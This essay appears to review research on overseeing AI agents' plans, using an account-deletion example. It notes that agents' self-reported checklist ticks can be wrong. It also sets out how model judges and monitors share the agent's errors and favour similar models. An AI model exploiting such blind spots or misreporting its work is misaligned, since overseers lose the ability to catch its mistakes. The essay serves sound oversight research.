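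Questions do have an advantage over a list of assumptions because the user has to answer them. A user can approve a plan without reading the assumptions, but can't answer "What counts as using the service?" without thinking about it at least briefly. The agent can also use both, asking about the few choices that would change the whole plan and listing its assumptions about the rest.

### Three studies of assumptions on screen

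The best evidence on how people use such a list comes from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which a person supervises an agent that browses the web and runs code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

#### What people missed

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. They could edit its plans, watch it work and take over the browser. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

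| Task | Wrong results | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the basket held two |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetisers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetisers |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a child's ticket price |

The aquarium task had the most hidden assumptions and the worst results. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Just two participants noticed this, one of them because the agent asked. The researchers counted such defaults as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise.

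Participants liked the agent's clarifying questions, and several wanted more of them, preferably all at once. But asking about every small choice would be a burden, so the researchers looked for a way to display the choices instead.

#### Three ways to summarise the work

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. Participants decided whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also say in each case that they didn't have enough information. (For some tasks, the researchers counted that as a right answer.)

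| Summary | What it displayed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, and two participants used its list of assumptions to find errors. One said it was helpful to see the other options the agent could have chosen. But participants spent about a third longer on the specification, and its tasks may have been easier, since each summary came with its own. The sample was also small, and the gap between 39% and 65% amounts to about six judgements out of 23.

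Participants' explanations are perhaps more informative than the scores. One said they double-checked when the agent took a different path from the one they would have taken. Another accepted a wrong answer and wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." These comments suggest that shared assumptions survive review because people look closely at the places where the agent differs from them, and so miss the mistakes they share with it.

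#### The final interface

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the ordinary Magentic-UI display, with links from each to the relevant screenshots and text. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary one. In each set, two results were right and two were wrong.

The table reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

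| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct results, two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface, a miss rate of 46%.

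The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary interface, participants' confidence averaged 5.0 when they rightly accepted a result and 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one, so lower confidence was some indication of an error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped to identify errors.

These findings are all tentative. The confidence finding is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its interval only just excludes zero. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. The accuracy data are compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. A study with a few hundred participants could easily produce different results.

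The study's design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the list of assumptions, because the new interface added highlights, links and a checklist at the same time. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks raised confidence, which is plausible because a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when the report was wrong. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and automatically generated lists might be worse. Participants could use the browser freely, so many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces.

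The participants were also reviewing finished work rather than a plan. But a reviewer of a plan has no results or screenshots to compare with the list, so there is no strong reason to expect her to do better. It would be sensible to avoid putting anything like a green tick on an assumption until someone other than the agent has checked it.

### Assumptions that nobody recognises

An agent can list only the choices it knows it has made. If "inactive" seems to have only one meaning, the agent may write down that the backup takes an hour and that the login records are complete, but leave out the assumption that matters, which is what "inactive" means. The reviewer then reads a list of true statements, which could be worse than no list because it suggests that the agent has thought about what might go wrong. In the third Magentic-UI study, two participants sensibly worried that the overview was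 missing something when it listed few or no assumptions.

AssumptionMiner's prompt suggests a partial remedy because it requires the model to give an alternative for every decision, whether or not it has doubts. A company could set a similar rule for plans. Wherever the agent turns a word from the request into a query, it would write down the word, the query and a case where the query doesn't match the word's meaning. For "inactive" and "no login for 12 months", the agent would have to try to think of someone who uses the service without logging in, though it might fail.

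If the agent does list the assumption, a reviewer who shares it can still read it and agree. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study decided that a result was correct partly because the assumptions made sense to them. How much protection the line gives then depends on its wording. The agent might write either of these:

- *Vague:* "The selected accounts are inactive."
- *Testable:* "Everyone who has used the service in the past 12 months appears in the login records. Evidence: none. This is false if any account on the deletion list has had traffic in that time."

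If "inactive" means "no login", the vague version is true of all 6,000 accounts by definition, so checking it would not expose the problem. The interface's maintainer would also miss the problem if she read "inactive" in her own sense.

She can see that the testable version is wrong. It helps much less with a reviewer who believes that all customers log in, since she may well accept it. But the agent has also written down what to look for and that nobody has looked, so she can ask for the traffic figures even if she has no doubts of her own. The agent could have written this version without knowing that the interface exists, as long as it recognised that counting logins is only one way to measure use.

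## Forming a judgement independent of the plan

When the agent's list leaves out an assumption, the reviewer has to find it herself while looking at a plan written as if it were true. Managers, psychologists and software engineers have developed several ways to think about a problem independently of someone else's framing. Most take a few minutes, and a reviewer can use them alone.

Some experiments on these techniques measure how much confidence people lose in a plan, some measure how many problems they list, and a few measure how many real flaws they find. Only the last of these measures bears directly on the miss rate. A technique that made a reviewer equally doubtful about every plan would lower her confidence without helping her tell flawed plans from sound ones. There is also very little evidence about agents' plans. Apart from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions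 for Execution Plans*, the experiments used either material that people had written or single recommendations from an AI system.

### Committing before opening the plan

In a commit-first review, the reviewer at first sees the request but not the plan. She writes down what must be true afterwards for the job to count as a success, what could go wrong, and roughly how she would do it herself. She saves the note, opens the plan and looks for differences. She asks the agent about each difference or checks it, even if the plan's version now seems better than hers.

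Psychologists use a similar procedure, the judge-advisor system, to measure how much advice sways people. In the version that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes, a participant makes a prediction and rates her confidence in it, reads an AI system's prediction and explanation, and then makes a final prediction. This procedure doesn't show whether predicting first helps, because that would require a comparison group who saw the advice straight away.

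In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on its wrong suggestions when the interface forced them to think than when it simply showed a suggestion and an explanation. But that result pools three designs, only one of which made people decide before seeing the suggestion. The others made them wait for it or click to ask for it. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

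*AI Knows Best?* (2025) provides more recent evidence from experienced tutors and people recruited online, who were asked to make decisions about tutoring. When the AI system was wrong, the tutors who saw its answer were also wrong 66% of the time, and the online participants 76% of the time. People who saw no AI answer were wrong significantly less often on the same questions, so the wrong answers led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Because this group never saw the AI's answer, the study can't show how many of them would have kept a correct answer after seeing a wrong one. Committing to an answer first also couldn't have prevented the mistakes this group made without help.

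Some people give up a correct answer when an AI disagrees. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier work in which people followed AI advice that conflicted with both their own assessment and an expert's, to their own detriment. People seem less likely to switch when they are more confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. For example, if people at one level of confidence switched half the time, people one level higher would switch about 37% of the time, and people two levels higher about 25%. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so the pattern isn't just due to confident people being right more often.

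A reviewer who commits to a judgement before reading the plan may therefore also become harder to persuade when she is wrong. According to the review of earlier work in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first. The review also notes that people trust advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. So a reviewer who writes "no login for a year" in her note and then finds the same assumption in the plan will probably be more certain of it than if she had written nothing.

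What she writes about matters as well. The table shows what two people might put down before seeing the account deletion plan.

| Part of the note | The maintainer of the programming interface | A reviewer who believes all customers log in |
|---|---|---|
| Success | No customer's software stops working | Nobody who uses the service loses an account |
| Hazards | Customers who connect through the interface never log in | Somebody on long leave loses an account |
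| Rough plan | Look at website logins and interface traffic | Find accounts with no login for 12 months |

The maintainer's note contradicts the plan in every row, so she would be unlikely to approve it by accident. The other reviewer's rough plan matches the agent's exactly, and the hazard she listed would at most lead to the 12 months being extended. Her success condition is more useful because it is about using the service, while the plan's query is about logging in. If the procedure requires her to identify the line of the plan that guarantees each success condition, she has to write down that a missing login shows an account is unused, though she may still believe it.

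Success conditions should therefore describe results, not methods. A rough plan is better for finding a missing step, such as the backup, because the reviewer can compare its steps with the agent's. Nobody has compared these kinds of note in any experiment, so this argument rests on the example.

Teams also have to decide whether the note is compulsory. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes an experiment with brain teasers in which participants could choose to answer alone before getting help from ChatGPT. This step was optional because the designers wanted a nudge that people could easily avoid. That is reasonable for puzzles, but if a plan includes a deletion that is hard to undo, the reviewers who most need to write the note are those who approve by default, and they would probably skip it if it were optional.

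*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for a bigger change, combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. A team can't average plans the way it can average numbers, but it can borrow part of the idea by using the original note to decide what to check. If the maintainer wrote that customers who use the interface never log in, somebody checks the traffic, even if she stopped worrying after reading the plan.

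### Considering the opposite

People often tell reviewers to read carefully and keep an open mind. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared that sort of advice with a more specific instruction. They thought many biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, an idea they traced to Francis Bacon.

One of their experiments examined how people weigh new evidence on capital punishment when they already have a view about it. The researchers asked some participants to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way. The other experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It worked whether the researchers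 gave the instruction outright or used materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

These results concern bias in judgement, and neither experiment counted flaws found in a plan. But they suggest that "please review this carefully" is a weak instruction. People who misjudge evidence usually think they are already being fair, and a reminder gives them nothing to do differently.

To apply the technique, a reviewer supposes that the reverse of a claim in the plan is true and asks how that could have come about. The choice of claim matters a lot. Reversing "12 months is long enough" leads to a discussion about 18 months. Reversing the plan's conclusion, that deleting these accounts harms nobody, leads to the better question of how people are using the accounts if some of the 6,000 are in daily use. A reviewer who has heard of the programming interface might well think of it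 then, although she would never have questioned the query.

The finding about materials suggests a way to build this into the review screen. Beside the list of accounts for deletion, the screen could have an empty box headed "Accounts on this list that somebody still uses", which the reviewer has to fill in or mark as checked. She may still fail to think of anyone. The technique helps only with assumptions she knows enough to question, so it does nothing for a reviewer who has never heard of the interface.

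### Supposing the plan has failed

The premortem asks people to imagine that a plan has already failed and to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article. In *The premortem*, Collins describes the procedure. A leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can, including ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. Afterwards, the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

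Klein gives an example from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it. The team already had the missing facts, and the premortem made it acceptable to bring them up. A person reviewing an agent's plan needs that permission less because she is unlikely to worry about offending software, though she might worry about holding up her colleagues.

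#### The 30% figure

Advocates of the premortem often say it makes people 30% better at predicting problems. The number comes from an article by Klein, who credits Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) with finding that imagining an event has already happened improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

Collins compared this with the study's finding that people came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Someone who would have listed ten reasons listed thirteen, and the extra three could be worthless. The 30% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many more flaws a reviewer will catch.

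#### Confidence and real risks

The direct experiments mostly measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students each use one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, the premortem lowered the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

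Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group ended up significantly less confident than the group given the unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group. That is mildly encouraging for a lone reviewer, but an experiment that small could easily miss a difference.

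In both studies, everyone judged the same plan, so the drop in confidence isn't evidence that people became better at telling good plans from bad ones. The drop might not depend on the plan's quality. People who explain how an event could happen tend to find it more likely afterwards, even when they know the event is hypothetical. A reviewer who spends five minutes explaining how a good plan could fail would probably trust it less too, and the company might get more false alarms without catching any more errors.

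The most relevant experiment that Collins describes, by Gallop and colleagues (2016), did look at real risks. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in a project to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges, who didn't know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams identified significantly more risks that scored well on both.

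The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the researchers could also check whether the teams found those risks. The premortem teams did better at this too. Finding the missed risks is much closer to catching a shared assumption than a change in confidence is, because the original planners presumably hadn't doubted the things that went wrong. But the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams, and the study compared premortems with brainstorming, not with an ordinary review.

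#### What people blame

People doing a premortem may also look for causes in the wrong place. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants who did a premortem put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather and bad luck, and did no more to improve their results than people in the other groups.

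These participants were explaining their own failures, so they had a motive to blame outside causes such as the weather. A reviewer has less reason to protect an agent's plan, unless she wrote the request and the mistake is partly hers. Her premortem might then list useful risks, such as a server outage, a corrupt backup and customers who don't read their email, but omit the false premise.

A small change to the question could help, though no experiment has tested it. The reviewer supposes that every step ran exactly as written and the result was still a disaster. This rules out outages and bugs as causes. If the agent backed up the data, selected the accounts correctly, sent every warning and deleted exactly what it had selected, the only remaining explanation is that somebody needed those accounts. The reviewer still has to work out who, but she is at least examining the plan's premises.

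#### A what-if question about AI plans

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested something close to a premortem on plans from an AI model. Each of the 214 participants read a plan and the draft based on it, and rated how ready they were for use. The participants then did one of the following:

- chose a step and identified an assumption that the AI might have made in it
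- chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed
- answered both of these questions, in that order
- clicked a button to proceed

Afterwards they rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error they had planted, so this experiment did measure whether people found flaws. The what-if group accepted flawed work most often and the assumptions group least often, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked the button. The study gives some reason to prefer the assumptions question to the what-if question, but doesn't establish that either is better than an ordinary review. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

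The accuracy results, which combine the flawed and sound plans, reverse after a statistical adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. In the raw data, people asked the assumptions question were the most accurate, followed by those asked both questions, those asked no question, and those asked the what-if question. After adjustment, the order is exactly the opposite, and people who answered the assumptions question have less than half the odds of being right compared with people asked no question. Tasks with planted errors were also harder than the others in the raw data but appear easier after adjustment. Adjustment can change a ranking, but two complete reversals are what one would expect if the researchers had accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. The adjusted result is good evidence that the assumptions question improved accuracy if they made this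 mistake, and that it reduced accuracy if they did not.

The what-if question also differs from a premortem by asking about the failure of one step. This keeps people's attention on what the plan contains, which may explain why the question did poorly, since one of the planted errors was a missing step. The assumptions question offered multiple-choice answers from GPT-4o, which had also written the plans. Participants could write their own answer instead, but those who kept to the options saw only assumptions that GPT-4o could identify.

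### Arguing against the plan

A devil's advocate only has to criticise the plan, while dialectical inquiry also requires a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. Cosier regards this requirement as the fundamental difference between the two techniques.

For the account deletion, a devil's advocate might write that the plan will cut off paying customers because logins are a poor measure of use. Someone using dialectical inquiry would reverse the plan's premise, assume that many customers never log in, and design a deletion that would still be safe, probably by selecting accounts by traffic. Comparing the two plans shows that they differ on a fact the company could look up.

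Most of the research comes from business strategy, where studies usually compare these techniques with simply giving managers an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both techniques had improved group performance over that approach. Schwenk also combined the existing experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

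"Exposed to" is an important qualification. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, participants received the criticism or the rival plan in writing or on video, so they didn't have to think of it themselves. A reviewer working alone has to come up with the objection herself, and if she believes that all customers log in, she may well object to something else, such as the plan's handling of backups.

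Studies have also produced conflicting results on which technique is better at exposing assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, though they took longer over their plans. In an earlier experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), the groups using dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions. The quality of the assumptions people write down is a relevant measure, but it isn't the same as finding the false one.

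#### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, doubts that people can get the benefits of disagreement by acting it out. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Each participant read what she thought were other people's arguments about how much compensation someone should get. Two of these people agreed with her that it should be low. In the conditions with dissent, another person argued for a high amount, either out of real conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenting arguments were word for word the same in both cases.

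Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. In a study of this kind, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of further support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by counting and rating the solutions people proposed. It compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, one whose real opinion was known to agree with the assigned position, one whose real opinion was known to conflict with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

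When groups look for more information, they tend to choose material that supports the option they already prefer. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, that real disagreement within the group prevented this better than appointing a devil's advocate did. Confidence seemed to be an important part of the reason.

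None of these studies counted flaws in a plan, but a group that looks for evidence on both sides is more likely to find the interface traffic. The findings are discouraging for a reviewer working alone. She knows that her own objections are an exercise, and once she has answered them she may feel entitled to approve the plan. Ending each objection with a factual question whose answer would settle it could reduce this danger, because "how many of these accounts had traffic last month?" needs an answer whether or not she asked it sincerely. Real disagreement has to come from another person or a different model.

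### Reading as a user, tester or maintainer

Software engineers use a technique called perspective-based reading to inspect requirements, the documents that describe what a program should do. Each reader takes the position of someone who will depend on the document and does a piece of that person's work. A reader in the tester's position writes test cases, one in the user's position describes how they would use the system, and one in the designer's position sketches a design. If the tester can't tell what the correct output should be, they have found a gap in the requirements. Experiments on this technique count real defects, unlike most research on premortems and devil's advocates.

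In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Victor Basili and colleagues tested this method with professional developers from a NASA laboratory, who inspected some documents in their usual way and others from an assigned perspective. Every statistically significant difference favoured the assigned perspectives. The advantage was clearer for documents about everyday systems than for documents from NASA's own work, possibly because people slip back into old habits when the material is familiar. That could be a problem for plan review, where reviewers mostly read about systems they already know.

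Later studies had mixed results. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) found that 60 developers at Bosch Telecom uncovered more defects in program code with perspective-based reading than with a checklist, and spent less effort per defect. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, divided 30 students equally among the user, tester and designer perspectives. The groups found defects at about the same rate and did not differ significantly in which defects they found.

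That undermines the usual argument for the technique, which is that a team covers more ground when its members read from different perspectives. It matters less for someone reviewing alone, who may still benefit from having a definite task. It also suggests that giving people different labels doesn't make them see things differently. Ten students reading as testers and ten reading as users still have much the same education and habits.

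A lone reviewer of the account deletion could take several roles in turn. None of the experiments used an agent's plan, so the right-hand column is a guess at what she would run into.

| Role | Task | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Describe the day after the deletion for three different customers | One whose software has stopped working |
| Tester | Invent three accounts the plan must keep and three it must delete, then apply the query to each by hand | An account in use that the query selects |
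| Maintainer of the programming interface | List what the interface will do when a deleted account sends a request | Requests from accounts the plan calls inactive |
| Support worker | Write the reply to the first complaint | That a suspended account would be easier to restore |

A reviewer who believes that everyone logs in may learn nothing from the customer role, because the three customers she imagines will all log in. The tester role has the same weakness, since she has to invent an account that contradicts her belief. The maintainer role is different because its name mentions the interface, so she can't do the task without thinking about requests that arrive without a login or checking whether there are any.

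In that case, the knowledge comes from whoever chose the roles. If the reviewer or the agent picks them after reading the plan, they will probably choose people the plan already mentions, such as account owners and database administrators. An inventory of every system that reads or writes customer accounts would be a better source of roles. It would include the interface even if nobody had thought of it in connection with inactive accounts.

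## Adding a second reviewer, human or model

A reviewer who reads a plan as if she were the interface's maintainer has to guess what the maintainer would say. The company could ask the maintainer directly, or ask another engineer on the reviewer's team or a second AI model, but these would not be equally useful. A second reviewer will catch the mistake in the account deletion only if they know something the first reviewer doesn't, see evidence she hasn't seen, or tend to make mistakes on different plans. Otherwise, their approval will look like confirmation but add almost nothing.

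### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

Three people who review the plan together may know enough between them to reject it, but the decisive fact may never come up. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong choice and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example in which a group of three chooses between two candidates, A and B.

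| Information | Who knows it before the discussion |
|---|---|
| Three good things about B | Everyone |
| One good thing about A | Everyone |
| A second good thing about A | Only the first member |
| A third good thing about A | Only the second member |
| A fourth good thing about A | Only the third member |

Each person knows three good things about B and two about A, so everyone starts out preferring B. Together they know four good things about A and three about B. When every member got all the information, groups chose A 83% of the time.

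The design comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, in which people acted as members of a political caucus. Stasser and Titus proposed that groups often fail to pool what they know because members mostly discuss information they all had beforehand and information that supports the choice they already prefer.

Probability explains part of this. If each of three people has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has an 87.5% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 50% chance. Discussion therefore favours shared facts even when nobody is deliberately withholding information.

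Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members got the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Reviewers could therefore discuss the backup and the 12-month limit at length, and feel they had been thorough, without improving the decision about the account deletion.

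Changing the discussion format can bring out more information. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information of both kinds than groups that talked freely. For plan review, a simpler option would be to ask each reviewer in advance to write down anything they know about these accounts that the plan doesn't mention, and to start the meeting with those notes. This might work well if the maintainer is in the room, but no format will bring out the fact that interface customers never log in if nobody present knows it.

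### Colleagues and outsiders

Companies sometimes bring in a reviewer from another team to question what insiders take for granted, a practice that research on groups only partly supports. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers were the most likely to get it right when everyone had the same clues, but when each person had clues that nobody else had, they did worse than groups in which two or all three members knew each other. The researchers attribute this to strangers combining their views and acquaintances pooling their information.

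A group with one outsider among colleagues still pooled its clues. But the experiment compared whole groups, so it doesn't show that the outsider contributed anything special. The experimenters could also distribute background knowledge equally, whereas an outsider reviewing a plan would lack much of what the team knows.

Whether an outsider will question an assumption depends on where it came from. If the team believes that everyone logs in because an outdated internal page says so, someone who has never read the page may well ask how the team knows. But if the team believes it because most people in the industry take "inactive" to mean "no login", an outsider from the same industry will probably believe it too. The maintainer of the interface, who is also from another team, is more useful than either outsider because her work has taught her a relevant fact. It therefore makes more sense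 to choose reviewers by the systems they know than by their distance from the team.

It also helps if the second person doesn't see the first person's approval. Otherwise each reviewer may assume the other has checked the hard part, and two reviewers could end up checking a plan less carefully than one would.

### How often models share a wrong answer

A second model is cheaper than a second person and can read every plan. Using one from a different company seems a sensible way to avoid repeating the agent's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This comes closer to measuring shared assumptions than the error correlation φ, which only reflects whether the models were wrong on the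 same questions.

| Source of the multiple-choice questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more, but changing developer removed only a little of the overlap. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. Agreement rose more, by over 5 points, if one of the models was more accurate by one standard deviation. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added roughly 7 points and sharing an architecture roughly 8.

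A different product name is also weak evidence of a different model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

They also worked out what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The judge passes any wrong answer it would have given itself, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. A judge also marks a right answer as wrong if it got the question wrong, so judges underestimated stronger models. If an agent's plan wrongly assumes that everyone logs in, a judge that makes the same assumption would pass it.

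#### A measure that adjusts for chance

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the raw rate of agreement reveals little about their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

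Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would pick the same option if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, and always commit fully to one option. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, with the same wrong option on a third of those 4. The expected agreement is about 65.3%. If the models are instead both right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on 10, they agree on 80%, and CAPA is 14.7/34.7, or 0.42. If they give different wrong answers on 5 of those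 10, CAPA falls to 0.28. φ is 0.375 in both cases.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

As agents improve, a second model may have less and less to add to the first, even though fewer errors get through overall. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 20% of plans and both wrong on 10%, while two strong models are each wrong on 5% and both wrong on 4%. The strong pair lets through fewer flawed plans, but its second model catches only a fifth of the first one's errors, compared with half for the weak pair.

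The researchers also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and this remained true after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The study can't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing how capable it is.

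### Judges that work differently

The models in both studies are old, and nearly all work in much the same way. A second reviewer with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, whereas an ordinary language model reasons before it answers.

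Decision models and language models graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared the grades with people's. They then took the 84 errors that each decision model, Jev and the Decider, had made most confidently, and checked how three recent language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. With each company's more expensive model, the rate of repeated errors fell to 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

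Combining the judges helped very little. A panel's middle verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member's. The researchers also used a decision model for cases where its confidence was above a cut-off and a language model for the rest. Even when they chose the cut-off using the human grades, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. Among items graded by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the graders disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human graders followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the judges made the same errors because they all read the same incomplete instructions in the most natural way, much as an agent and a reviewer do with "inactive". Shared training may also explain the errors. The Decider's training code uses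 an OpenAI model to label some of its examples, so products from different companies may still have learned from the same model.

### What pooling removes and what it leaves

Using several judges can still help, even though they make many of the same mistakes. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues inserted errors into scientific papers and had six models look for them using the same review software. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and the six together caught 83.3%.

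Both results make sense if some misses are peculiar to one model and others are common to all. Individually, the six models caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, only 0.7% of the errors would have escaped all six, but 16.7% did. Pooling removed about two fifths of GPT-5.5's misses and left the other three fifths, which every model shared.

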